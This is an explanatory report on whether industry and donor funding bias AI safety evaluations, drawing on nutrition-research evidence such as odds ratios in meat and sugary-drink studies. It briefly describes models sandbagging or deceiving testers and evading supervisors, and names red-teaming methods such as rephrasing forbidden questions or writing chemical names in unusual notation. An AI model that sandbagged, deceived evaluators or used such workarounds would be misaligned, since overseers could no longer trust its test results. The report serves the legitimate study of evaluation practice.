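# Does industry funding bias AI safety evaluations as it has biased nutrition research?

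## How funding can bias research, and who evaluates AI models for safety

Funding bias is the tendency of research to favour whoever paid for it. Researchers look for it by comparing many industry-funded papers on a question with other papers on the same question, and they have repeatedly found it in studies of food. AI raises the same concern because the companies that build the most capable models run many of the safety tests on those models themselves, and outsiders need their permission to test a model before its release.

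### Results, conclusions and spin

Suppose a cereal maker pays a university team to find out whether its oat cereal lowers cholesterol. The team recruits 120 adults, gives 60 of them the cereal for eight weeks and asks the other 60 to keep eating their usual breakfast. Cholesterol falls by 2% among the cereal eaters and by 1% among the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. These measurements are the study's *result*. The team ends its paper with the sentence "Oat cereal can play a valuable part in a heart-healthy diet." This is the study's *conclusion*, which is what the team says the measurements mean. The sentence isn't exactly false, but most readers would think the cereal had lowered cholesterol, and the trial gave them no good reason to think so. Wording a conclusion more favourably than the results warrant is called *spin*.

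The team also has a *conflict of interest*, a financial or personal stake that could sway a researcher's judgement, whether or not it does. Adrian Hernandez, a vice dean at Duke University's medical school, said at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023) that merely having an interest does not create a conflict. For example, a member of the cereal team who owns shares in an airline has a financial interest but no conflict, because the shares have no bearing on cholesterol.

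A *funding effect* is a statistical link between who paid for a study and what it concludes, whatever the cause. A single study can't reveal one, even if its conclusions are badly spun, so detecting it takes many studies. Suppose someone collects 100 cereal trials, 50 funded by manufacturers and 50 by public bodies, and finds favourable conclusions in 40 of the manufacturer-funded trials and 25 of the publicly funded ones. That gap is a funding effect. It might come from spin. It might also come from manufacturers funding only trials of cereals that already looked promising, in which case their more favourable conclusions would be correct.

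So funding can bias research without fraud, and without the researchers knowing it. Some influence is deliberate, though. At the same workshop, David Michaels, a public health professor at George Washington University, described consulting firms that companies hire to manufacture doubt about the harms of their products, a practice he traced to the tobacco industry. Hernandez's own story involved no fraud or orders. A large drug trial he had helped to run finished in 2011 with "pretty neutral" results, and the sponsor had little interest in paying for further analysis. He kept the data. Another company might want to use them one day, and he might then unintentionally favour research questions that suited it. The cereal team could be influenced in the same way when it chooses what the comparison group eats. Porridge and pastries are both defensible, but a team that hopes for another grant may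 lean slightly towards pastries, which are more likely to make the cereal look good.

### What a safety evaluation tests

An AI *safety evaluation* is a test or review of whether an AI model, or a company's handling of it, could cause serious harm. Four kinds are relevant to this report.

Tests of dangerous capability measure whether a model can do something that would be harmful in the wrong hands, such as advising on work with a virus or breaking into a computer network. Many are *benchmarks*, which are exams with a fixed set of questions and a marking scheme. Others are experiments on people. In an uplift study, some participants attempt a task with the model and others without it, and the difference in their results shows how much the model helped. *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a study of planning for biological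 attacks, published in January 2024, in which participants' own expertise made more difference to their success than access to a model did. The models of that time were far weaker than today's. In all of these tests, a low score is good news for the company that made the model, and the score alone doesn't show whether the model could have done better.

Behavioural tests examine what a model tends to do, which may differ from what it can do. For example, they check whether it deceives its users or tries to get around the people supervising it. A model can spoil these tests by *sandbagging*, which means performing badly on purpose, or hiding what it can do, when it detects that someone is testing it. Some evaluators therefore ask to read the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers.

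To test safeguards, testers try to break the protections that a company has put around a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests. This is often called red-teaming. Testers rephrase forbidden questions, spread them over a long conversation, or write chemical names in an unusual notation. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, acknowledges that a safeguard may block a direct request but not an indirect one.

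The remaining kind is a review of a company's own risk report. Reviewers check whether the company's evidence supports its claims, and they may run no new tests. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced models, reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic using internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers a later Anthropic report, drew on evidence that included answers to more than two dozen questions and a version of the report with five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public one.

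### One evaluation, from the choice of risk to the system card

A company may want to know whether its new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Nobody can test that directly, so evaluators measure proxies. CSET suggests two for this case, the model's score on biology questions and the time it saves someone drawing up a plan. A model might score well on the questions and still be little use to an amateur in a laboratory.

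The company also needs a threshold to compare the score against. According to the Frontier Model Forum, its members typically set capability thresholds in a written framework, and a model that crosses one triggers further work on safeguards. OpenAI's framework is called the Preparedness Framework, and one of its levels is "High".

The evaluators then set the protocol, which covers the questions, their wording, the number of attempts and who marks the answers. The marker is often another language model. *Best Practice*, guidance on these steps from a group of government bodies called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends checking automated marks against human judgement on a representative sample. The evaluators must also choose which version of the model to test. A version that refuses dangerous questions will fail a biology exam regardless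 of how much biology it knows, so companies sometimes supply a "helpful-only" version, which answers any request.

Test results also depend on *elicitation*, the effort that evaluators put into getting a model to show the most it can do. They may rewrite the prompts over several runs until the model stops misunderstanding the task. The International Network warns that evaluators can badly underestimate a model without effective elicitation, and that they can also err by tuning their methods too closely to one test. It asks them to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the score. Elicitation has no natural stopping point. Even though both teams' reports will be honest, a team that stops early, because the release date is near or the score already looks plausible, will report a lower capability than a team that carries on.

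The company then uses the scores to judge whether the model has crossed the threshold, and it may also seek other evidence. For GPT-5, OpenAI had biologists and other specialists work through their own scenarios with a helpful-only model and rate how much it would help a novice, according to *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025). If the model has crossed the threshold, staff add safeguards, test them, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

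When a company releases a model, it reports its tests in a public document called a *system card*. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), OpenAI treated all three models in the family as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but none as High in AI self-improvement. It also said that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks". That claim is a conclusion OpenAI drew from results such as scores and attack rates, and OpenAI has a financial interest in selling the models.

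### Who runs the evaluations

The core of this work is *in-house evaluation*, in which the company that built the model tests it. The company pays the staff, gives them access and decides what goes into the card. This approach has merit because nobody knows a system better than the people who built it. The Frontier Model Forum holds that outside assessment can complement internal work but cannot replace it.

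An *outside evaluator* is an organisation that evaluates a model it did not build, whether or not the builder pays it. Some are paid contractors. They may add expertise that the company lacks, check its methods, or run tests of their own design. The company pays them and controls their access to the model. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that it reviewed and approved its assessors' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It said that it offered all of them compensation, that some declined, and that no payment depended on the findings.

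Evaluators who decline company fees have to find their salaries elsewhere. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But testing a large model is expensive, and an evaluator that takes no fee may still accept free use of the model or credits towards it. It also needs access to unreleased models. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) includes the remark that when companies give this access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side." An unpaid evaluator may also have to show the company its report before publication, and the company may hold a *redaction right*, a contractual right to remove material from it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which drew on access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a statement that, except where noted, nothing redacted was important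 to its conclusions.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that until recently these outsiders often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. An *embedded evaluator* is an outside evaluator whose staff work inside the company, with access to non-public systems and data. This arrangement is very new. Anthropic announced an embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, in September 2026. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, said that it had begun giving a team from METR access like an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as evaluators.

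Embedded evaluators work under different funding and access terms. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and desks. Transluce can request more access during its work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Anthropic says that METR will publish its risk assessments, and OpenAI told NPR that its assessors could publish after OpenAI had redacted confidential information (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). The publication terms are still in dispute. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) reports that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators publish, out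 of concern for trade secrets.

The last arrangement is evaluation by government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Taxpayers fund these institutes, so the company's money is not involved, but the company still controls access to its models. OpenAI, for example, describes its work with both institutes as collaboration. An institute generally decides what to publish, within any confidentiality terms it accepted in exchange for access. It can also affect a model's release without publishing anything. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says that the company showed the models' capabilities to the US government before launch and then, at the government's request, began the release with a small group of trusted partners.

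### Biased compared with what?

In the cereal example, researchers can look for funding bias by comparing the results of manufacturers' trials with those of everyone else's. Before release, AI models have almost no independent evaluations to use for such a comparison, because even an evaluator that refuses all payment works with the company's permission and often under its redactions. A company can therefore give up paying evaluators and still control their access to the model and what they publish.

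Comparing a company's own test results with an outside team's results for the same model can't by itself show whether the company is biased. If the outside team finds less danger, it may have had only two weeks and a version of the model that refused half the questions. If it finds more, it may be better at getting the model to show what it can do, or it may have set a test that was easier for the model. Neither team's result can be checked against a known correct answer. In an early note on outside testing, UK AISI judged the science too new for evaluators to certify that a system is safe.

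A cereal maker wants research to find that cereal is healthy, but it is less obvious which finding an AI company would prefer. If its model scores high on hacking, the company may face delay and costly safeguards, but it can also cite the score to customers who want a strong programmer. Here, a biased evaluation is one whose conclusions are more reassuring than the model deserves because of who ran it or paid for it. Showing this for any one system card would require knowing what a different team, with the same access and time but no stake in the result, would have written about the same model.

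## Four views on company money and AI safety evaluations

Without that other team to compare with, people have argued about AI evaluations mostly by analogy with older industries and by tracing who pays, employs or is friends with whom. Some critics expect AI companies' money to bias evaluations as tobacco and food companies' money biased research. Others think the analogy fails because AI companies need accurate tests and may profit from sounding dangerous. Several outside evaluators seem to worry less about payment than about who controls access and publication. Another group, mostly political critics, thinks evaluations are biased towards alarm because donors who fear a catastrophe pay many of the evaluators. People on opposite sides often cite the same facts.

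### Company money will bias AI research as it biased older fields

In an early version of this argument, published in 2021, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla likened the way large technology companies fund academic research to the way tobacco companies once did. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, applies the tobacco comparison to AI safety research and cites a 2020 study of a handful of prestigious universities, which found that 88% of AI faculty and 97% of ethics faculty had at some point worked for a large technology company or taken its money. These figures show how common the ties are but not whether they changed anyone's conclusions, and "at some point" could include a summer job from years earlier.

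Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, give a fuller version. Evidence that a product does harm can lead to regulation, and regulation can cut profits, so a company has a reason to obstruct or distort the evidence. Tobacco and asbestos companies did so for decades. The paper is mostly about social media, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect much the same from AI. They think technology companies are in an unusually strong position because the companies hold the data. Anyone could study smokers, but only Meta has the records of what Facebook showed to whom. The researchers compare this to a world in which only oil companies had data on how fossil fuels affect the climate, and had convincing legal reasons to keep it private. AI companies have a similar advantage with their unreleased models.

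Company money can bias a field even when every researcher is honest. Suppose 50 scientists study the side effects of a drug, and ten of them use methods that tend to miss those effects. The manufacturer gives those ten large grants and doesn't interfere with their work. They can then run more studies, publish more papers and win promotion, and after some years they are reviewing other scientists' work. The published evidence now makes the drug look safer, although nobody altered a finding. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this "industrial selection". They say something similar happened with drugs for irregular heartbeats, when manufacturers funded scientists whose methods tended to show that the drugs were safe and effective. An AI company could bias evaluations in the same way by inviting back the evaluators whose methods it finds reasonable.

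Another phrase in the paper, "independence by permission", comes from the observer who oversaw a collaboration between Meta and academics. The lead academics could choose their team only from people who had worked with Meta on an earlier project, and Meta had to approve every experiment. Outside evaluators of AI models work on roughly similar terms. But the paper mostly documents the conduct of social media companies, and its claim about AI is largely a forecast.

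In November 2026 the paper's lead author, Bak-Coleman, extended the argument to evaluators that take no fees from AI companies. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations that had published a letter asking companies to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Bak-Coleman objects that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, that the charities set up organisations which call themselves independent evaluators, and that staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. One example is Page Hedley, who runs an evaluator called Guidelight and had earlier advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, a charity that funds work in the same field.

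Bak-Coleman then asks readers to imagine that the companies are BP and Shell, the charity is "Carboniferous Giving" and the evaluator is "Cleaner Futures". He asks whether anyone would think that putting a charity between the oil companies and the evaluator had removed the companies' influence. A relevant test in METR's own policy on conflicts is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every conflict would trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman expects the reply that some investors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold their shares. He answers that the structure matters more than any individual's intentions, and that the public's perception of independence matters as well as the reality.

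That answer makes the argument easier to defend but narrower. An evaluator could fail the reasonable-outsider test and still get every finding right. The post doesn't identify an evaluation that was too lenient, so it is better evidence about whether the public will trust these organisations than about whether their conclusions are biased.

Gyges (2026) is blunter, answering the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with the subtitle "No." Gyges was replying to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had proposed embedding evaluators such as METR inside AI companies and had cited the government supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. Gyges's main objection is that METR is too close socially to people at AI companies. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of these companies, and that it works from a research centre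 that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with ties this close would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

Gyges also examines METR's financial ties to AI companies. METR refuses cash from these companies but accepts tokens (free use of their models), which are the main thing they sell. The main donors to Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, are investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Gyges says METR seems to have mostly cut its direct tie to Coefficient, but it recently received ten million dollars from a programme that Coefficient had funded at RAND, a research institute. Gyges suspects that everyone understood from the start where this money would end up, but admits to having no proof.

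Two further objections are about power. METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands, so METR couldn't even record most of what happens there. Anthropic can also end the arrangement at any time, which a bank can't do to its supervisor.

Much of this is a mostly successful attack on Amodei's analogy. METR had already disclaimed the role of auditor. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes its statement that it "has not intended to claim to have audited anything", and METR described its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots. Gyges's other points are not equally relevant to bias. A staff shortage would make METR miss problems at any company, even one it disliked, whereas friendships and shared donors could push its judgement in one direction.

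### AI companies have reasons to want accurate tests

Critics of the comparison with nutrition research make different arguments and don't all agree with each other. One argument is that the tests serve different purposes. A cereal maker pays for a cholesterol trial largely to show the results to other people, and it can sell the cereal whatever the trial finds. An AI company also uses safety evaluations to decide which safeguards to build. If it fools itself about a model's ability to help with a cyberattack, it may release the model with weak protections and then be held responsible for a resulting attack.

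The companies' own account of outside testing fits this. The Frontier Model Forum describes assessors who re-run a company's tests when a result is surprising or close to a danger threshold. It also describes reviewers who look for specific reasoning errors, such as treating a failure to find danger as proof that there is none, or citing the data that support a conclusion and dismissing the rest. A company that wants to know the truth would have good reason to ask for these checks. But the Forum is the companies' association, and its account covers practices that members use or have only considered, so it doesn't show how often the checks happen or what happens when a reviewer objects.

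Another argument concerns expertise. A White House official told Axios that the companies know more about AI than anyone else, and added, "These people are not 12-year-olds" (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). The same article reports that AI companies and safety officials respond to complaints about close ties by saying that the research community has always been small and that people who have worked at the leading companies are well suited to evaluating models.

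Even the critics accept part of this. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that companies are often in a unique position to detect the harms of their products. But they point to Exxon, whose scientists made remarkably accurate projections of global warming in the late 1970s, which the company chose not to disclose. This seems to me the weakest point in the case for trusting the companies, because a company's need for accurate tests is a much better reason to believe the results it sees privately than the conclusions it publishes.

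Defenders can answer that AI companies do publish unflattering findings. In September 2026 OpenAI identified six new safety incidents and published a proposed system for reporting them to the public. In December Anthropic broadly accepted METR's findings about its research. METR had found that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from using AI to do the research. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, told a committee of British MPs that the company broadly agreed with these findings and that they were serious.

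Neither example proves much. Henry Papadatos, who directs the nonprofit SaferAI, told Axios that disclosures like OpenAI's were good but depended only on the companies' goodwill. Readers also can't tell from six published incidents how many went unpublished. A finding that Anthropic's research has doubled in speed will worry an MP, but it may please an investor.

Tobacco companies never advertised that their cigarettes were unusually deadly, whereas some leaders of AI companies regularly warn about their own products. Hiscott, who otherwise favours the tobacco comparison, treats this as one of its limits. She also gives a "cynical" explanation for the warnings: by stressing or even overstating the risks, these leaders present themselves as the only people who can manage them, and so gain influence over their own regulation. If so, a company might prefer a frightening evaluation to a reassuring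 one.

The direction of any bias may be easier to predict if claims about a model's capability are separated from claims about its safeguards. A company can gain by exaggerating either one, since it can market a model as both powerful enough to help a skilled hacker and reliably protected against that use. The argument that making a model seem dangerous helps sell it is therefore a reason to doubt that companies understate capability, but it gives almost no reason to think that they are candid about safeguards or the risk that remains.

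### Control of access and publication matters more than payment

Outside evaluators rarely state this view as a general claim, but it shows in what they negotiate for and disclose. METR refuses fees and says that donations fund its work, yet its reports still open with a notice about redactions, which suggests that fees are not the main danger.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) includes a notice explaining that Anthropic had a right to redact material, but METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had used it and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. If a company removed the two most worrying of twelve pieces of evidence from a review that had no such notice, readers would think the remaining ten were all there were. A notice would at least let them know that something was missing and whether it affected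 the conclusion.

METR makes a similar distinction when describing its earlier report on four companies. The companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they "had no editorial control". This protects the evaluator's wording but doesn't let anyone else check it against the evidence. When Liam Byrne, who chairs the MPs' committee, asked about the redactions in METR's report on Anthropic's research, White refused to supply the full version because the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Anthropic has also said that some of its safety information could be useful to malicious actors. These may be good reasons, but readers still have to trust METR.

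The researcher Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is premature to talk of auditing AI companies because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on tests of their models' behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra worries that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on judgements they can't inspect. This would be a problem even if the evaluator had no conflict of interest.

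Access raises the same difficulty at an earlier stage. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that outside researchers would get "employee level" access, but NPR reported in November that the company's pilot programme appeared much more restrictive. A team that sees only the finished model can't report on how the company trained it, whoever pays the team's salaries. Evaluators and their critics partly agree about access. Bak-Coleman's second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), identifies the hope of future access as a way to influence current evaluations. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access, but ranks this as the least of the problems.

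METR's record counts against the strongest form of this worry. METR depends on Anthropic's permission but has still criticised the company in public. When Anthropic argued in February 2026 that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, METR (2026) replied that the company's report did not adequately support that conclusion. Anthropic did not end METR's access after this criticism, and widened it in October. In November METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

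So dependence on access hasn't silenced METR. It may still have softened what METR wrote, and a company can gain credibility by tolerating moderate criticism. Evaluators also have an interest in this argument. An organisation that has already given up company fees but still relies on company access looks better if people worry about fees rather than access. METR's willingness to publicise its redaction terms is therefore a point in its favour.

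### Donors who fear catastrophe push evaluators towards alarm

Many of the donors behind AI safety work belong to, or sympathise with, *effective altruism*, a movement whose members try to work out by careful reasoning how to do the most good. It dates from 2009, when the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded a group whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Many followers later came to believe that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and began working to prevent this.

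In September 2026 the Trump administration began to target the effective altruism movement. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused it of "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called its ideology "dangerous". Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports these attacks and describes them as a way for opponents of regulation to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation. That anxiety extends beyond the movement. In a Politico poll cited in the article, 63% of Americans said that AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

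Other critics have targeted the evaluators themselves. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) describes "a partisan class of ostensibly neutral experts" who use government ties, industry allies and media pressure to become overseers of AI. The foundation, an advocacy group, likens them to the researchers who studied online disinformation, whom it accuses of promoting censorship. Part of its evidence is that METR's chief executive has supported open borders, which has little bearing on whether METR can measure a model's abilities. Curi reports that critics have singled out people at METR for their ties both to effective altruism and to the companies they would be policing. Those two complaints imply opposite biases, and the article gives no example of an evaluation that exaggerated a danger.

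Kevin Bass makes the most explicit argument about money. In a post on X, Bass (2026) wrote that Good Ventures, billionaire Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, held Anthropic shares worth more than $7.7 billion, up from $500 million about 16 months earlier. According to Bass, the same pool of money supports METR and the Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI, so one set of donors is "selling the problem, and then selling the solution". Bass also says METR is on Anthropic's payroll. METR says it takes no funding from the leading AI companies, and even Gyges, a critic of METR, thinks METR has mostly cut its direct tie to Coefficient Giving.

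Bass's argument also contains a tension. If METR's donors grow richer as Anthropic grows, METR has a reason to avoid any conclusion that would stop Anthropic, which is what Bak-Coleman fears. To explain why METR would also raise alarm, Bass adds that fear of AI creates excitement about Anthropic's models and leads to regulation that suits the company. Together, these claims imply that evaluators will make AI sound frightening but never find that Anthropic should stop. This could be tested, though Bass offers no test.

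A better case for bias towards alarm needs no conspiracy, since everyone involved can be sincere. It can apply Bak-Coleman and colleagues' argument about industrial selection to donors instead of companies. A donor who thinks catastrophe is likely will tend to fund researchers who take the danger seriously, and those researchers will design tests that look for it. If an evaluator reports year after year that there is nothing to worry about, its donors may decide that their money would do more good elsewhere.

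Academics from a different political direction have made a related complaint, criticising AI safety's ties to effective altruism for fostering "ideological homogeneity" and excluding outsiders, as Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) note in *Studying People to Study AI*. A field where most people think alike could exaggerate some dangers, but it could equally overlook others, such as discrimination by systems already in use. METR also agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, which is hard to explain if its donors' fears decide its conclusions. But one review is weak evidence, particularly since METR also reported a possible missed warning.

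### Where the views part

Suppose four teams evaluate the same new model. The first is the company's own staff, and the second is a contractor the company pays. The third is a nonprofit funded by donations from people worried about catastrophe, and it must let the company redact its report. The fourth is publicly funded, has the same access as the company's staff, and is completely free to publish.

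If Bak-Coleman and Gyges are right, the staff and the contractor will reach more reassuring conclusions than the public team. So will the nonprofit, because its donors own shares in AI companies and its employees have friends there. If the companies' defenders are right, the differences won't depend on financial ties. The company's staff may even report the most dangerous capabilities, since they know best how to elicit them from the model.

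If access and publication matter most, the contractor's report and the nonprofit's will be similar, even though only the contractor took a fee. Both will contain less information than the public team's report, though the gap will be smaller in the private versions the company sees before redacting them. If worried donors bias evaluators towards alarm, the nonprofit will sound more alarmed than the public team about the same evidence.

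No public team yet has that kind of access and freedom, so the dispute has to be broken into smaller ones. The oldest is over whether industry money biases food research. People who expect bias in AI safety evaluations rely heavily on the finding that industry-funded food research tends to favor its funders, and the analogy is much weaker if the money didn't cause that pattern.

If industry funding distorts nutrition research, it does so through particular choices, such as which trials get published. People who expect the same bias in AI safety evaluations think evaluators make closely equivalent choices, such as how hard to try to draw out a model's capabilities. The companies' defenders can reply that a company that cheats on these choices misleads itself as well as the public.

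The views disagree most directly about whether companies' own evaluations are more favorable than outside ones. A consistent gap would count against the companies' defenders, unless differences in skill or access explained it. Finding no gap would count against Bak-Coleman, although he could say that the outside evaluators share the companies' bias.

Hardly anyone in this debate thinks that refusing company money is enough. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Stanciuc reports that the company has also said pooled or government funding would be better than its direct payments to Accenture. The dispute is over what problems would remain without company fees. Gyges would point to friends and donors, and Bass to a shared ideology, while METR's own notices point to redactions.

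These diagnoses call for different remedies. Disclosing conflicts might help readers discount a report by someone with friends at the company, but it can't restore a deleted page. Public funding would replace both the companies' fees and the money from worried donors, but the company would still decide what the evaluator may see. Fixing a test's design in advance limits the choices a biased team can make later, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues doubt that this binds a company, which can run the study in private, look at the results, and then decide whether to register it. Someone who mainly fears alarmism would want evaluators with different beliefs about AI to test the same model, and rules about company money wouldn't make that happen.

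## What food research shows about funders and conclusions

Most researchers who have compared industry-funded food research with other food research have found more favourable conclusions in the industry-funded papers. Their estimates of the gap range from barely detectable to very large. The gap probably does vary between industries, since a meat trade association has more to fear from health research than an oat miller does. The estimates also differ because researchers express the gap in ratios that look alike but mean different things. Even a very large gap could exist without the funding having changed anyone's conclusions.

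### Drinks, meat and the odds ratio

In the first systematic study, *Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles*, Lesser, Ebbeling and colleagues (2007) collected 206 articles from 1999 to 2003 on the health effects of soft drinks, juice and milk. Two of the team classified each article's conclusion as favourable, neutral or unfavourable to the drink, working from text with the title, authors, journal and funding removed. Another member classified the funders without seeing the articles. Only 111 articles declared any funding. Industry had paid for all of the work in 24 of these and for none of it in 52. The team left the rest, which had mixed funding, out of the comparison.

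The starkest difference was among interventional studies, in which people consume the drink and researchers measure the effect. None of the 16 industry-funded studies had an unfavourable conclusion, compared with 7 of the 19 (37%) without industry funding. These samples are small, and if the team had classified three of those seven conclusions as neutral, chance would have been a plausible explanation for the difference.

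Across all article types, Lesser and colleagues reported an odds ratio of 7.61, where 1 would mean no difference. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 1.27 to 45.73, so the true funding effect could be slight or huge. The figure also depends on analytical choices. It leaves out articles with neutral conclusions, and counting those as favourable lowers it to 6.18. Before the team adjusted for the year, the type of drink and the authors' own conflicts of interest, the odds ratio was 4.17, according to Womack in *Nutrition data follow sponsorship*.

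*Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?* (Teimouri, Sievert and colleagues, 2026) has far more data, covering 500 studies of meat and health from 2014 to 2023. One reviewer classified the conclusions before learning of any industry ties, and a second checked a tenth of them. About half of all the conclusions were unfavourable to meat. Only one of the 63 studies that declared meat industry funding, mostly from trade associations such as the American Beef Checkoff, reached an unfavourable conclusion.

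These are the counts for favourable conclusions:

| | Favourable | Neutral, mixed or unfavourable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry-funded | 47 | 16 | 63 |
| Independently funded | 38 | 329 | 367 |

The *odds* of a favourable conclusion are the number of studies that reached one divided by the number that didn't. The odds are 47 divided by 16, or 2.94, for industry-funded studies and 38 divided by 329, or 0.116, for independently funded studies. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an *odds ratio* of about 25.

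About 75% of the industry-funded studies favoured meat, against 10% of the independent ones, so the industry-funded studies were about seven times as likely to favour it. This ratio of proportions is usually called a risk ratio. The figure of 25 is an odds ratio, which most people will misread as "25 times as likely". The two measures are close when an outcome is rare in both groups, but they differ widely when it is common in one of them, as it is here.

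Researchers accept odds ratios because logistic regression, the usual method of adjusting for other differences between studies, produces them. An odds ratio also doesn't depend on which outcome you count. If you count the studies that did *not* favour meat, they were 90% of the independent ones and 25% of the industry-funded ones, a ratio of about 3.5, which makes the same difference look half as large. The odds ratio is 25 either way.

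The headline figure from Teimouri and colleagues is an odds ratio of 16.4. They describe studies with industry ties as "16 times more likely" to report favourable conclusions, which again misreads odds as probability. The figure covers studies with any industry tie, including those whose authors worked for the industry or declared a conflict of interest. Including these ties adds only 15 studies and lowers the odds ratio slightly, from 25 to about 23. Most of the fall to 16.4 came when the team adjusted for each study's design and quality checklist score, which they could do for only 391 studies. The interval around the adjusted figure runs from 7.5 to 35.8.

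About 9% of studies with no industry tie favoured meat. From that baseline, an odds ratio of 16.4 would mean that roughly 60% of studies with ties favoured it, which again makes them about seven times as likely to be favourable.

Lesser and colleagues wrongly described their own odds ratios as "four to eight times more likely", and Harvard's Nutrition Source, a public information website, repeats the mistake. The same page says industry-sponsored health studies are "about 30 times more likely" to report statistically significant findings in the sponsor's favour. No large study has found an effect close to that size. The most likely explanation is that someone turned 30% into 30 times.

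### Reviews of a single question

Two teams studied review articles instead of trials. Authors who review the same question have broadly the same research to read, so a sponsor has less room to pick a convenient topic.

Bes-Rastrollo, Schulze and colleagues (2013), in *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Reporting Bias*, found 17 systematic reviews of whether sugary drinks cause weight gain. One reached different conclusions for adults and children, which made 18 conclusions in all. Five of the six conclusions from reviews with food industry ties were that there was no clear link, compared with two of the other 12 (risk ratio 5, confidence interval 1.29 to 19.34). The two people who classified the conclusions didn't know about the ties and agreed on 93% of their classifications. The one review with a tie that did find a link had declared a connection to the Institute for Public Health and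 Water Research, which, judging by its name, may not have had an interest in selling sugar.

Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero (2016), in *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship*, examined 31 reviews of how artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. All four reviews funded by the sweetener industry had favourable conclusions, and all four funded by its competitors in the sugar and water industries had unfavourable ones. Eight reviews is a tiny sample, but if funding had nothing to do with the conclusions, four favourable and four unfavourable reviews would all match their sponsors' interests only about once in 70 times.

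The other 23 reviews declared no industry funding, and 15 of them were favourable. Fourteen of the 23 had at least one author with a financial tie to the food industry, and all 14 were favourable. Only one of the other nine was. The original paper gave this last figure as four of nine in places, which *Correction* (Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero, 2020) fixed. Sorting reviews only by who funded them therefore makes the effect of industry money look rather weak, and can miss most of the money that matters. However, the same two people coded the conclusions and looked up the authors' ties, so knowing one could have biased their judgement of the other.

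In the sweetener study, all four reviews funded by the sweetener industry had favourable conclusions, and three had favourable results. Among the 23 reviews without industry funding, 15 had favourable conclusions but only one had favourable results. Much of this gap, which looks like spin by independently funded authors, may come from the coding rules. Mandrioli and colleagues counted an inconclusive conclusion as favourable to the drink but mixed results as unfavourable. They also found the results of nine of the 23 reviews too unclear to classify.

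Both of these studies are small, and a broader review was less conclusive. Hansen, Lundh and colleagues (2019), in *Financial conflicts of interest in systematic reviews*, judged it uncertain whether authors' financial conflicts are associated with different results. They still advised people to read the conclusions of reviews with such conflicts sceptically.

### Why other comparisons find less

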